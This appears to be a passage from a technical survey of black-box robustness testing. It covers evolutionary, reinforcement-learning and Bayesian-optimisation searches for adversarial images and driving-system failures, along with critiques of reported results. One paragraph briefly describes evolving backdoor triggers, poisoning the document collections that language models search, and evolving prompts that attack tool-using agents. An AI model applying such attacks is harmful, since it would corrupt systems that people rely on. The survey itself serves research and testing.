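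EvoBA compares less well with AutoZOOM, one of the newer gradient-estimating attacks. AutoZOOM's published averages are 86 queries on CIFAR-10 and 99 on handwritten digits, while EvoBA averages 179 and 301. On ImageNet, EvoBA uses fewer queries, averaging 1,242 to AutoZOOM's 1,695. The two attacks ran on different networks, so these differences are not reliable evidence that either method is better.

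### EvolBA and networks that return only a label

EvoBA needs the probability of the predicted label, whereas EvolBA, the attack with 150,528 variables, needs only the label. Because the label shows only whether an image is misclassified, Tajima and Ono start from an image of random noise, which the network already misclassifies, and minimise its L2 distance from the original photograph. They give a penalty of 1,000 to any sample that the network classifies correctly.

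The usual CMA-ES update would move the mean towards the original photograph and into the region that the network classifies correctly. To avoid this, EvolBA combines the directions of the best misclassified samples with the reversed directions of the correctly classified ones. It moves the mean in this combined direction, keeping it misclassified, and then uses a binary search to bring it as close to the photograph as possible without it being classified correctly.

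Tajima and Ono compared it with HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the boundary between right and wrong labels, and with Boundary Attack, which explores that boundary at random. These are the average L2 distances over 50 photographs, where lower is better:

| Network | EvolBA, 10,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 10,000 | EvolBA, 30,000 | HopSkipJump, 30,000 | Boundary Attack, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
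| VGG19 | 6.51 | 5.70 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.78 | 5.82 | 3.52 | 3.07 | 4.28 |
| Inception-v3 | 3.70 | 41.15 | 1.85 | 31.48 | 2.05 |
| ViT | 6.71 | 6.23 | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.65 |

After 30,000 queries, EvolBA had the smallest perturbations on three of the four networks. With a third of that budget, HopSkipJump was ahead on three of the four, so the ranking depends on when the tester stops. HopSkipJump's result on Inception-v3 is so poor that there was probably a problem with the search or its settings. Boundary Attack, which explores randomly, reached 2.05 on that network, close to EvolBA's 1.85.

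### Fewer pixels or more successes

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether a second objective helps. Each of their strategies is a variable-length list of pixels to change. A mutation adds random pixel changes, deletes one, or adjusts one with the differential evolution formula. The main objective is to minimise the lead of the network's original label over the strongest rival label. The multi-objective versions also minimise the number of changed pixels.

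The experiments tested five algorithms on 150 ImageNet photographs and five networks, with ten runs for each combination and 37,500 runs in all. Each run had a population of 20 and a limit of 600 generations, which allows about 12,000 evaluations. The experiments used only photographs that VGG19 classified correctly with 80% to 90% confidence, so they provide little evidence about images on which a network is nearly certain.

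The single-objective version succeeded most often, and the NSGA-II version changed the fewest pixels. This is expected because NSGA-II keeps some strategies that change very few pixels even if they leave the label unchanged, so less of its population is used to search for failures.

A simple clean-up may make the second objective less important. Bartlett and colleagues moved the changed pixels back towards their original colours as long as the wrong label remained. For one photograph of a spaniel, this cut the single-objective result from 28 pixels to 3 and the NSGA-II result from 16 to 2. Another multi-objective algorithm, MOEA/D, had changed 6,098 pixels, and the clean-up reduced those to 3, though it took 82 minutes instead of about half a minute. The comparison did not include random search, so it shows which version of differential evolution suits which goal, but not how much evolution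 helped.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Dong and colleagues describe several recent studies that apply the same loop to more than pixels. LADDER (2025) uses evolutionary search to design the marks that trigger a backdoor, with one objective for effectiveness and another for stealth. DIGA (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to write misleading passages for the document collections that some language models search before answering. T-MAP (2026) evolves prompts for AI agents that use software tools and evaluates each prompt by the sequence of tool calls that follows.

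T-MAP is a quality-diversity method. Such methods divide the possible behaviours into types and keep the best strategy found for each. The search can therefore keep a prompt that causes a new kind of failure even if it scores lower than a prompt that causes a familiar kind.

Dong and colleagues warn that many studies in this field change several things at once, such as how they represent a strategy, what they maximise, and how many queries they allow. This makes it hard to isolate evolution's contribution. In GenAttack, for example, the shortcuts saved far more queries than using evolution instead of a query-efficient gradient estimate did.

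### How well the case for evolution holds up

Supporters of evolutionary search argue that it needs no gradient, handles discrete variables and mixes of discrete and continuous ones, runs in parallel, and can return many failures from one search.

The claim about gradients has good support. Some defences compress an image or reduce its number of colours before the network receives it, which leaves no useful gradient. GenAttack succeeded against them on 89% and 95% of ImageNet images, while ZOO succeeded on 0% and 8%. But randomness in the network increases the number of queries needed. Against a defence that randomly drops pixels, Alzantot and colleagues had to average 32 queries for every fitness score. The attack succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, with a median of about 188,000 queries.

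Some evolutionary algorithms handle discrete choices better than others. A genetic algorithm only copies entries, so it works as well for a choice between rain, fog and snow as for a noise level. Differential evolution subtracts one strategy from another, and CMA-ES averages them. Subtracting or averaging unordered choices, such as random seeds, is meaningless unless the tester first finds a sensible way to turn them into numbers.

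Evaluating children in parallel can save a lot of time. EvoBA took 1.91 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and SimBA took 26.15 seconds, although their query counts were similar, because a network can process all the children in a generation together. Generations must still run one after another. If every evaluation required an hour of training, as it might in a search over labels, Bartlett and colleagues' full budget would take 500 days on one machine. Twenty machines would cut this to 25 days, but more would not help because each generation has only 20 children, a limit that random search does not have.

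Most of these attacks don't use the population to collect different failures, although it could in principle contain many. EvoBA and GenAttack stop at the first success. Su and colleagues found several wrong labels for the same image, but they did so by running several searches. NSGA-II and quality-diversity methods, by contrast, are designed to keep different strategies.

The results of an evolutionary attack depend on its settings, and tuning them takes queries that are easy to overlook. On handwritten digits, raising EvoBA's generation size from 10 to 40 tripled the average number of queries, from 301 to 894, but lowered the number of changed pixels from 29 to 22. In EvolBA's preliminary tests, the final distance was 60.51 with an initial step size of 1 and 2.37 with a step size of 0.001. Tajima and Ono tried about 20 combinations of three settings on ten images each, at up to 30,000 queries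 per image, or roughly 6 million queries in total. This is four times as many as the attack on all 50 test images for one network.

Some of this tuning was probably based on noise. Apparently identical settings gave a distance of 2.19 in one test and 2.26 in another, and several differences between settings were no larger than this 0.07 gap.

Tajima and Ono note that CMA-ES also searches rather locally and can converge too early on a poor solution, so they added a jump that blends part of a fractal pattern into the current image. In the main experiment, the jump improved the final distance by at most 0.13 and sometimes made it slightly worse. Its timing had a larger effect in preliminary tests. Jumping after 10,000 queries left perturbations about one and a half times as large as jumping after 1,000, because a late jump discards progress and leaves too few queries to recover it.

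## Reinforcement learning as a search method

An evolutionary algorithm scores complete strategies, whereas reinforcement learning can build a strategy step by step and learn which choices tend to work. This suits tests in which the surroundings change, such as a drive through traffic. Testers also use reinforcement learning to attack single images, although an image doesn't change on its own.

### States, actions and rewards

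The agent is the program that learns. At each step, it observes a state, which describes the current situation, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Rewards are often discounted, so that a reward arriving k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

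In the example with blur, noise and brightness, the state is the list of levels (b, n, l), starting at (0, 0, 0). Each action raises one factor by one level, and an episode has five steps. The reward is the rise in J, the drop in accuracy. From the formula for J, raising blur earns 2 + n, raising noise earns 3 + b − l, and raising brightness earns 1 − n. Here are two episodes that both end at the best strategy, (2, 3, 0):

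| Order of actions | Rewards | Return | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise three times, then blur twice | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 19 | 15.06 |
| Blur twice, then noise three times | 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 19 | 14.78 |

Without a discount, the return always equals the final J, because the intermediate values cancel:

(J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J₅ − J₄) = J₅ − J₀ = J₅.

The policy with the highest return therefore ends at the strategy with the highest J, which is also the best strategy in the original problem. This works because the best strategy uses all five levels. If a milder strategy could be best, the agent would need an extra action to stop early. A discount makes a strategy's return depend on the order of its steps, even though that order does not matter to the tester here.

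### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

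Suppose all the entries start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. From (2, 2, 0), the agent raises noise, receives a reward of 5 and finishes the episode. The entry for raising noise becomes 0 + 0.5 × (5 + 0 − 0) = 2.5. In a later episode, the agent raises blur from (1, 2, 0), receives a reward of 4 and arrives at (2, 2, 0), where the best entry is now 2.5. The entry for raising blur from (1, 2, 0) becomes 0.5 × (4 + 2.5) = 3.25. Information about late rewards gradually spreads back to earlier choices through these updates. The agent also takes a random action from time to time so that it doesn't settle on the first good path it finds.

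Q-learning is a poor choice for a problem this small. Its table has 105 entries, for 35 unfinished states with three actions each, but there are only 56 strategies to test. Taking the action with the highest immediate reward at every step also leads from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 3, 0), in at most 15 evaluations.

Larger problems need a way to apply experience from one state to similar ones. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that can estimate values for states it has never visited. It still needs a limited list of actions, because it chooses between them by comparing their values. Actor-critic methods avoid the need for such a list by training an actor to produce actions and a critic to predict how well those actions will do.

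### When the order of steps is real

For a single image, the order in which the agent raises blur and noise is only a result of formulating the search as a series of steps. The tester applies the finished strategy in a fixed order, so only the final levels matter. Building the strategy in steps can also waste evaluations, since the agent needs five to complete a strategy that an evolutionary algorithm would evaluate once.

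The order of events matters in a driving test. The tested car faces a different problem if a van brakes before a pedestrian steps into the road than if the pedestrian steps out first. A reinforcement learning agent can watch how the car responds before it chooses the next disturbance.

An evolutionary search could also find such failures if the simulator always responds to the same actions in the same way, because a tester could then write out the whole sequence of actions in advance. The reinforcement learning agent may have an advantage because it gets feedback during the drive. When the simulator behaves randomly, the agent can also adapt to what happens, which a fixed sequence can't do.

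### An image attack with custom distortions

*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) presents RLAB, a platform that lets the tester choose the kind of distortion. RLAB divides an image into small patches and ranks them by sensitivity, meaning how much distorting each one changes the probability of the correct label. The agent, a type of DQN, decides how many of the most sensitive patches to distort and how many patches to clear of earlier distortions. Its reward is the shift of probability towards wrong labels, divided by the increase in L2 distance. The process repeats until the network misclassifies the image.

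On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network, every filter had a 100% success rate:

| Filter | Reported average queries | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 166 | 2.48 |
| Brightness | 266 | 3.93 |
| Gaussian blur | 201 | 5.33 |
| Dead pixels | 75 | 13.58 |

Dead pixels needed the fewest queries but changed the images most, so the query count alone doesn't show which distortion the network resists best. In the main comparison with other attacks, Sarkar and colleagues report 178 queries for Gaussian noise and 401 for Square Attack, a random search that adds coloured squares.

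RLAB's reported query counts almost certainly omit most of its evaluations. A 224 × 224 image contains 12,544 patches of 2 × 2 pixels, and a black-box tester can learn the effect of distorting a patch only by running the network on the altered image. Ranking the patches once therefore takes 12,544 evaluations, about 70 times the reported average. Sarkar and colleagues call this analysis inexpensive because a graphics processor can handle many images in parallel. That saves time, but a paid service would normally charge for every image. The reported "queries" seem to be the agent's steps, which makes the comparison with Square Attack misleading. Training the agent beforehand on other images took further evaluations.

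It's also unclear how much the agent contributes. The ranking already determines which patches matter, and the agent only chooses how many to change. The main experiments vary the patch size and filter strength, but they don't replace the agent with a fixed rule, such as always distorting the eight most sensitive patches.

### RIBA

A more recent attack drops the steps altogether. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, published RIBA in September 2026. Its state is the original image, which never changes, and each action is a complete perturbation. An episode therefore has only one step, and the return is a single reward:

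log(probability of the strongest wrong label) − log(probability of the correct label).

RIBA starts from scratch for each image. The actor stores a mean and a standard deviation for each of 3,072 colour values and draws perturbations from these distributions. A formula keeps every change within the L-infinity limit. The critic is a tiny network that learns to predict the reward from the perturbations tried so far. After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times, using the critic's predictions instead of further queries. The critic therefore serves as a surrogate model for the network under test.

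Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack on three ordinary networks. The averages and medians cover successful attacks only:

| Network and images | Square Attack: success / average / median queries | RIBA: success / average / median queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 147 / 67 | 100% / 107 / 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 99.6% / 221 / 31 | 99.2% / 239 / 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 99.9% / 204 / 102 | 100% / 311 / 79 |

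RIBA clearly did better on ResNet-18, where it needed 27% fewer queries on average and its median was 25% lower. On ViT-B/16, its median was 23% lower but its average was 52% higher, so it must have needed very many queries for some images. On Inception-v3, its average was higher and its median was more than twice as high.

On Inception-v3, RIBA needed fewer queries than Square Attack only for the hardest images. For the hardest 5%, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779. The averages for the other 95% work out at about 143 queries for RIBA and 86 for Square Attack. Krone and colleagues attribute Square Attack's quick successes to its starting pattern, which its inventors designed for convolutional networks such as Inception-v3.

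The ResNet-18 comparison is also somewhat biased towards RIBA, because Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on that network and those images but ran Square Attack with its recommended settings. In a test on 200 images, their choice of reward mattered more than the difference between the two attacks. Removing the logarithms from the reward raised RIBA's average from 107 queries to 579, compared with 147 for Square Attack.

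RIBA also matched projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. Both succeeded on 18% of images, but the test used only 100 images.

RIBA can also submit several perturbations together. With eight at a time, it called the ResNet-18 network 24 times per image instead of 107. This saves time, but it doesn't save money if the service charges per image, because RIBA evaluated more perturbations in total.

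### Searching for the likeliest failure

When a test unfolds over time, finding some failure can be too easy. Another driver can always swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, and no car could avoid every such collision. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the goal as

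maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , subject to the path ending in a failure.

Here xₜ is the disturbance the agent chooses at step t, such as a gust of wind or another driver's action, and p is its probability in state sₜ. The agent's reward at each step before the end is log p, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. At the end, it receives a bonus R if the system failed and −d otherwise, where d measures how far the system was from failing. Rewards are not discounted, because discounting would distort the probability of the path.

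For a worked example, take the disturbances that Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, allow for another car. At each step, the probability is 0.976 for no disturbance, 0.01 for a medium speed-up and 0.001 for a major one. Suppose these three paths each last ten steps:

| Path | Outcome | Probability | Sum of log p |
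|---|---|---|---|
| One major speed-up | Collision | 0.00080 | −7.13 |
| Two medium speed-ups | Collision | 0.000082 | −9.40 |
| No disturbance | Misses by 5 metres | 0.78 | −0.24 |

The single major speed-up is about ten times as likely as the two medium ones, so it is the better answer. But if R were 0, the agent would choose to miss, because −0.24 − 5 = −5.24 is higher than −7.13. With R at 100, both collisions score far above the miss, and the agent still chooses the more likely collision.

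The answer also depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If a major speed-up had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the path with two medium speed-ups would be slightly more likely. Corso and colleagues chose their probabilities without real driving data, so the failure they call likeliest is the likeliest only under their assumptions.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They had only a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so their agent chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, which determined the disturbances. Replaying the same seeds reproduced the same flight, so the agent could return to any earlier moment and try a different seed. Because the seeds have no meaningful order, the agent could learn that one seed led to trouble, but not that stronger gusts are generally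 worse.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the seeds. This method builds a tree of possible sequences and mostly extends the branches with the best average returns, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. It completes each new path at random, then uses the return to update the averages along the branch. The team used it to find likely near mid-air collisions and reported their findings to the developers of ACAS X. Another version ran two simulators in parallel to find cases in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not.

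The probability of the most likely failure path is also an upper limit on the probability of any other single path to failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) make this argument in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, but warn that the search can get stuck at a local optimum, in which case the limit doesn't hold. The limit is also a poor guide to the total risk, because ten thousand different paths with a probability of one in two million each would add up to a 0.5% chance of failure.

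Corso and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the whole distribution of failures. If v(s) is the probability of failure from state s, their policy chooses disturbance x with probability

p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s),

where s′ is the state that follows. This policy produces only failures, each as often as its share of the total probability of failure. The difficulty lies in computing v. In their model, each car can be in 900 states, which makes 810,000 combinations for two cars and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for five. They had to approximate v, but still found more failures than their sampling baselines in both the two-car and the five-car scenario.

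Adaptive stress testing works with several search algorithms. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists versions based on tree search, deep reinforcement learning and the exploration method Go-Explore. Researchers still use the approach, for example in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

### MORLOT

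A driving system must meet many requirements, and a search that targets only one can waste its whole budget if that requirement is nearly impossible to violate. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) addresses this problem with MORLOT, which combines Q-learning with many-objective search. Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser, a network-based driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The car had to stay in its lane, avoid vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, reach its destination in time, and obey traffic lights.

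MORLOT keeps a separate Q-table for each of the six requirements. At each step, it selects the unviolated requirement with the highest latest reward, which should be the one closest to a violation, and usually takes the best action from that requirement's Q-table. The 17 actions include slightly changing the speed or steering of the vehicle in front, moving a pedestrian and thickening the fog. For most requirements, the reward is 1 divided by the distance to a violation, or 1,000,000 once a violation occurs.

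A test could last up to 2,500 steps, which allows about 10³⁰⁷⁶ sequences of actions. Ul Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with random search and two evolutionary methods, MOSA and FITEST, giving each method ten four-hour runs on each of three routes. MORLOT found violations of significantly more requirements on every route. It made the car collide with the vehicle in front in 22 of its 30 runs, while the other methods never did so in their combined 90 runs. Ul Haq and colleagues attributed MORLOT's success to its ability to observe the effect of each change before choosing the next, whereas the evolutionary methods had to fix the whole sequence in advance.

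### The replication

A difference in how the program counted collisions explains MORLOT's lead over random search. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) reran the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and traced the difference to a setting. By default, random search got credit for a collision only if the calculated distance between the objects reached zero. When the simulator's sensors registered a collision, that distance was usually small but above zero, so the collision didn't count. For MORLOT, the program set the distance to the required value whenever a sensor registered a collision.

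Giamattei and colleagues ran random search both ways, with 20 four-hour runs per method and route. These are the average numbers of violations per run, with collisions with the vehicle in front in brackets:

| Route | MORLOT | Random, sensors counted | Random, sensors ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 (1.40) | 6.20 (1.50) | 1.70 (0) |
| Left turn | 16.35 (9.60) | 15.35 (9.20) | 5.50 (0) |
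| Right turn | 5.45 (0.60) | 5.30 (0.45) | 1.10 (0) |

With the sensors counted, MORLOT and random search violated about the same number of requirements, and the difference was not significant on any route. The replication did not include MOSA or FITEST, but neither produced any collisions with the vehicle in front in the original comparison, which suggests that the same problem may have affected them. If so, that comparison provides little evidence about evolutionary search either.

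Giamattei and colleagues also investigated why MORLOT hadn't learned anything useful. Its state combined 19 continuous values, including positions, speeds and weather, and the Q-table gained a new row at almost every step. The agent therefore rarely returned to a state already in the table, and a Q-table can't guide the choice of action in states it doesn't contain.

The rewards caused further problems. The reward for missing the destination was highest at the start and fell as the car drove on, almost regardless of what the agent did. The reward for hitting fixed objects was high on average, although no method caused such a collision. After violating the easier requirements, MORLOT spent much of its remaining time on the requirement to avoid fixed objects.

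### A better agent, and what remains unsettled

In an extension, Giamattei and colleagues replaced the Q-table with a DQN and kept only one goal, a collision with the vehicle in front. They also ended each episode once the tested car had overtaken that vehicle. The DQN caused significantly more collisions than random search on the straight and right-turn routes, about twice as many, but significantly fewer on the left-turn route. Q-learning with the same single goal did no better than random search on any route, so the improvement came from the DQN and not just the simpler task.

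The DQN failed on the left turn because of its reward. It received a higher reward when the two vehicles were closer together, so it learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the tested car. On the right-turn route, this often pushed the front vehicle into an obstacle and left it partly blocking the lane, where the tested car hit it. On the left-turn route, the same behaviour rarely led to a collision. Random search benefited from the road layout there, because its actions mostly cancelled out and sent the front vehicle straight ahead into an obstacle at the start of the bend.

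Giamattei and colleagues suggest using the estimated probability of a collision as the reward, describing positions relative to the tested car, and giving the agent larger actions such as "change lane". They did not test these changes. Ul Haq and colleagues have since documented the detection setting in the instructions for their program.

Later work compared ways to combine several goals. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared an agent that averages its rewards into one number with an agent that learns a separate value for each goal. They tested another driving system, Interfuser, on six roads in CARLA. The two agents were about equally effective in many cases, but the agent with separate values found more violations and a wider range of scenarios, while the agent with averaged rewards found more severe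 violations. The study aimed to find out which kind of reinforcement learning to use, not whether reinforcement learning beats random search.

*Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) compares a DQN with random sampling in a small simulation experiment. Across five random seeds, the DQN reached at least one state that qualified for review in 99.83% of episodes, compared with 5.17% for random sampling. The researchers call the result preliminary, and the experiment used a reduced version of the testing problems they ultimately want to study.

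## Sequential model-based optimisation

If one evaluation takes minutes or hours, a tester can afford a lot of computation to decide which strategy to try next. Sequential model-based optimisation makes this decision with a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the objective function for strategies the search has not yet evaluated. The search runs in a loop:

1. Evaluate a few strategies, usually random ones.
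2. Fit the surrogate to all the scores so far.
3. Compute an acquisition function for untested candidates, which combines the surrogate's prediction with its uncertainty, and pick the candidate with the highest value.
4. Evaluate that candidate on the real network, add its score to the data and return to step 2.

An evolutionary algorithm discards low-scoring strategies. The surrogate learns from them too, because they help to show which regions aren't worth searching.

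### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, and "Bayesian optimisation" normally means a search that uses one. A Gaussian process starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how closely the scores of two strategies x and x′ should be related. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), which is 1 for identical strategies and falls towards 0 as the distance d between them grows. The length scale ℓ controls how quickly it falls.

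Kim, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inexact Acquisition*, give the predicted mean and variance for an untested strategy x:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + τI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + τI)⁻¹k(x)

Here y is the list of scores so far, k(x) lists the similarity of x to each evaluated strategy, and K contains the similarities between the evaluated strategies. The identity matrix is I, and τ is the variance of the noise in the scores. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The variance is largest far from any evaluated strategy.

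With a single noise-free evaluation, the formulas simplify to μ = ky and σ² = 1 − k². Suppose the tester has rescaled the scores so that a typical strategy scores 0, and the evaluated strategy scored 2. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to it has a predicted mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. A candidate with a similarity of 0.1 has a predicted mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.99, so the evaluation provides almost no information about it.

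Noise leaves some uncertainty even about strategies the search has already tried. With τ at 0.25, the standard deviation at the evaluated strategy is 0.45 instead of 0, so a second evaluation could be worthwhile. This matters for label flips, whose scores depend on the random seed of the training run.

### Choosing the next strategy

The upper confidence bound (UCB) adds the uncertainty to the prediction:

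UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x).

The weight κ sets how much the search values uncertainty. GP-UCB is the combination of this rule with a Gaussian process.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, f*, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI(x) = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ.

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best strategy so far lowers accuracy by 18 points, and there are two candidates:

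| Candidate | Mean | Deviation | UCB with κ = 1 | Chance of beating 18 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1 | 17 | 2.3% | 0.008 |
| B | 14 | 4 | 18 | 15.9% | 0.33 |

Both rules pick B, although its predicted score is lower. A would have to score two standard deviations above its prediction to equal the record, while B would need only one. However, UCB would pick A if its weight κ were below 2/3.

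Finding the candidate with the highest acquisition value can be hard, because the acquisition function usually has many local peaks. Kim and colleagues prove that an approximate answer is enough under certain conditions. If the search takes the best of a set of random candidates at each step, and the size of that set grows in proportion to the number of evaluations, the average shortfall from the best possible score still tends to zero. An earlier analysis required about t^(2d) candidates at step t with d variables, or 10⁴⁰ for ten variables at the hundredth step.

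The proof assumes that the objective is smooth, so it suits the margin score better than a yes-or-no score for misclassification.

### Parzen estimators for discrete and conditional choices

A Gaussian process needs a distance between strategies, which is hard to define for unordered choices such as the type of attack. The tree-structured Parzen estimator, which Bergstra and colleagues introduced in 2011, doesn't need one. It splits the evaluated strategies into a good group, such as the top quarter, and the rest. It then estimates how common each setting is in the two groups and favours candidates with a high ratio

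l(x)/g(x),

where l is the estimated probability of x in the good group and g is its probability in the other.

Suppose a tester has tried 20 attacks, each with either cross-entropy or the margin score as its objective. Four of the five best attacks used the margin, as did five of the other 15. Dividing each objective's share of the best attacks by its share of the rest gives (4/5)/(5/15) = 2.4 for the margin and (1/5)/(10/15) = 0.3 for cross-entropy, so the next attack will probably use the margin. The estimator also gives every option a little extra probability so that a few bad results can't rule one out. For numerical settings, it places a smooth bump on each observed value and adds up the bumps.

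"Tree-structured" refers to choices that exist only after other choices. For example, the number of gradient steps is a setting only for attacks that use gradients, so the estimator learns about it only from trials of those attacks. The usual version also estimates each setting separately, which is a weakness when settings interact. It can learn that blur and noise are each common among good strategies, but not that blur works best with a particular level of noise.

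### An automated search for adaptive attacks

An early use of this estimator in robustness testing was a search over attack algorithms. Defences often fail against adaptive attacks, which experts tailor to each defence. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tried to automate part of the expert's work. Their tool searches over eight basic attacks, their settings, the loss each one maximises, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer that hides the gradient. The tool needs access to the network's implementation.

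The tool first tests every available network change with a standard attack. It then builds an attack sequence greedily, choosing each attack for the images on which the earlier ones failed. For each place in the sequence, the Parzen estimator proposes 64 attacks, and the tool tries them on only 100 images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains, which avoids running poor attacks on the whole test set.

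Yao and colleagues compared their search with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on 24 defences for CIFAR-10. On ten of them, the search lowered robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly after the attack) by at least 3 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The largest gain was against a defence that rejects suspicious inputs. AutoAttack left its robust accuracy at 77.64%, while a sequence of three discovered attacks reduced it to 39.54% and a sequence of eight to 26.87%. The best attack by the defence's inventors had reduced it to 31.6%.

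On five leading networks trained on attacked images, the search changed AutoAttack's result by less than 0.1 points. It therefore helped mainly with unusual defences, where a standard attack might use the wrong loss or follow a misleading gradient. Human experts beat the tool on two defences, where they reduced robust accuracy to 0.16% and 0%, compared with the tool's 2.31% and 3.07%.

AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defence, so this comparison is better evidence for searching over attacks than for the Parzen estimator in particular. In a separate test, adding random attacks and useless losses made the search space four times as large. The search still found equally strong attacks, but took 1.5 times as long.

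### Too many variables and too many observations

Bayesian optimisation works best with few variables. If each evaluation is informative about a quarter of every variable's range, covering the space takes 4² = 16 evaluations with two variables but 4¹⁰, about a million, with ten. The guarantee that Kim and colleagues prove also weakens as variables are added. It depends on how much information the evaluations can give the surrogate, and for the kernel above, the known upper bound on this measure grows like (log T)^(d+1) for T evaluations and d variables. Ignoring constants, the bound after 1,000 evaluations is about 330 for two variables and 1.7 billion for ten. The guarantee is useless when the bound is that large, although the search may still do well if only a few variables matter.

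Gaussian processes also become slow to fit as the number of evaluations grows. The matrix K has a row and a column for every evaluation, and solving the equations takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the evaluation count. For 10,000 evaluations, K has 100 million entries and an exact solution takes on the order of a trillion steps. A sparse Gaussian process summarises the data with m representative points, which reduces the work to about Tm² steps for T evaluations. With 256 points, that is roughly 1,500 times fewer steps, but the surrogate is less exact.

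### BayesWarp

Cendra and colleagues made Bayesian optimisation over billions of weights possible by searching in only 64 directions. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) reduces the number of variables much further for images. Its tool, BayesWarp, which appeared in June 2026, first uses white-box access to compute a saliency map, an estimate of how strongly each pixel influences the prediction. It then keeps the most influential 10% of pixels, draws boxes around them, and merges nearby boxes. The boxes cover at most 60% of the image.

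BayesWarp then lays a grid of n × n cells over this region. One number per cell sets how much to brighten or darken it, with smooth transitions between cells. The value of n is 1 for handwritten digits, 2 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet photographs. At each step, the search draws 32 random changes to the grid, uses a sparse Gaussian process to compute their upper confidence bounds, and applies the one with the highest bound. If the score barely changes, the search adds random noise to the pixels.

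The search targets one wrong class after another. If t is the probability of the target class and o that of the original class, the score is

λt − (1 − λ)o, with λ = t/(t + o).

The score used by Duan and colleagues is an ordinary margin between the target and original classes. They present λ as an adaptive weight that gradually shifts the search from weakening the original class to promoting the target, but substituting λ into the score gives (t² − o²)/(t + o), which equals t − o.

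The experiments used 100 correctly classified images per data set and 10,000 mutations (altered copies) per image. The table shows the average number of failures over five runs for the version that uses the SmoothGrad saliency method. Each of the last two columns shows the results with one part of BayesWarp removed. "Random choice" keeps the salient region but picks the changes to the grid at random.

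| Network | Best rival (rounded) | BayesWarp | Whole image | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, digits | 1,820 | 3,190.4 | 1,925.1 | 159.5 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 1,650 | 3,828.9 | 2,088.4 | 191.4 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 4,120 | 4,752.0 | 2,580.6 | 237.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4,090 | 5,264.6 | 3,106.1 | 263.2 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 4,630 | 5,754.1 | 2,685.3 | 287.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4,390 | 5,604.2 | 2,914.2 | 280.2 |

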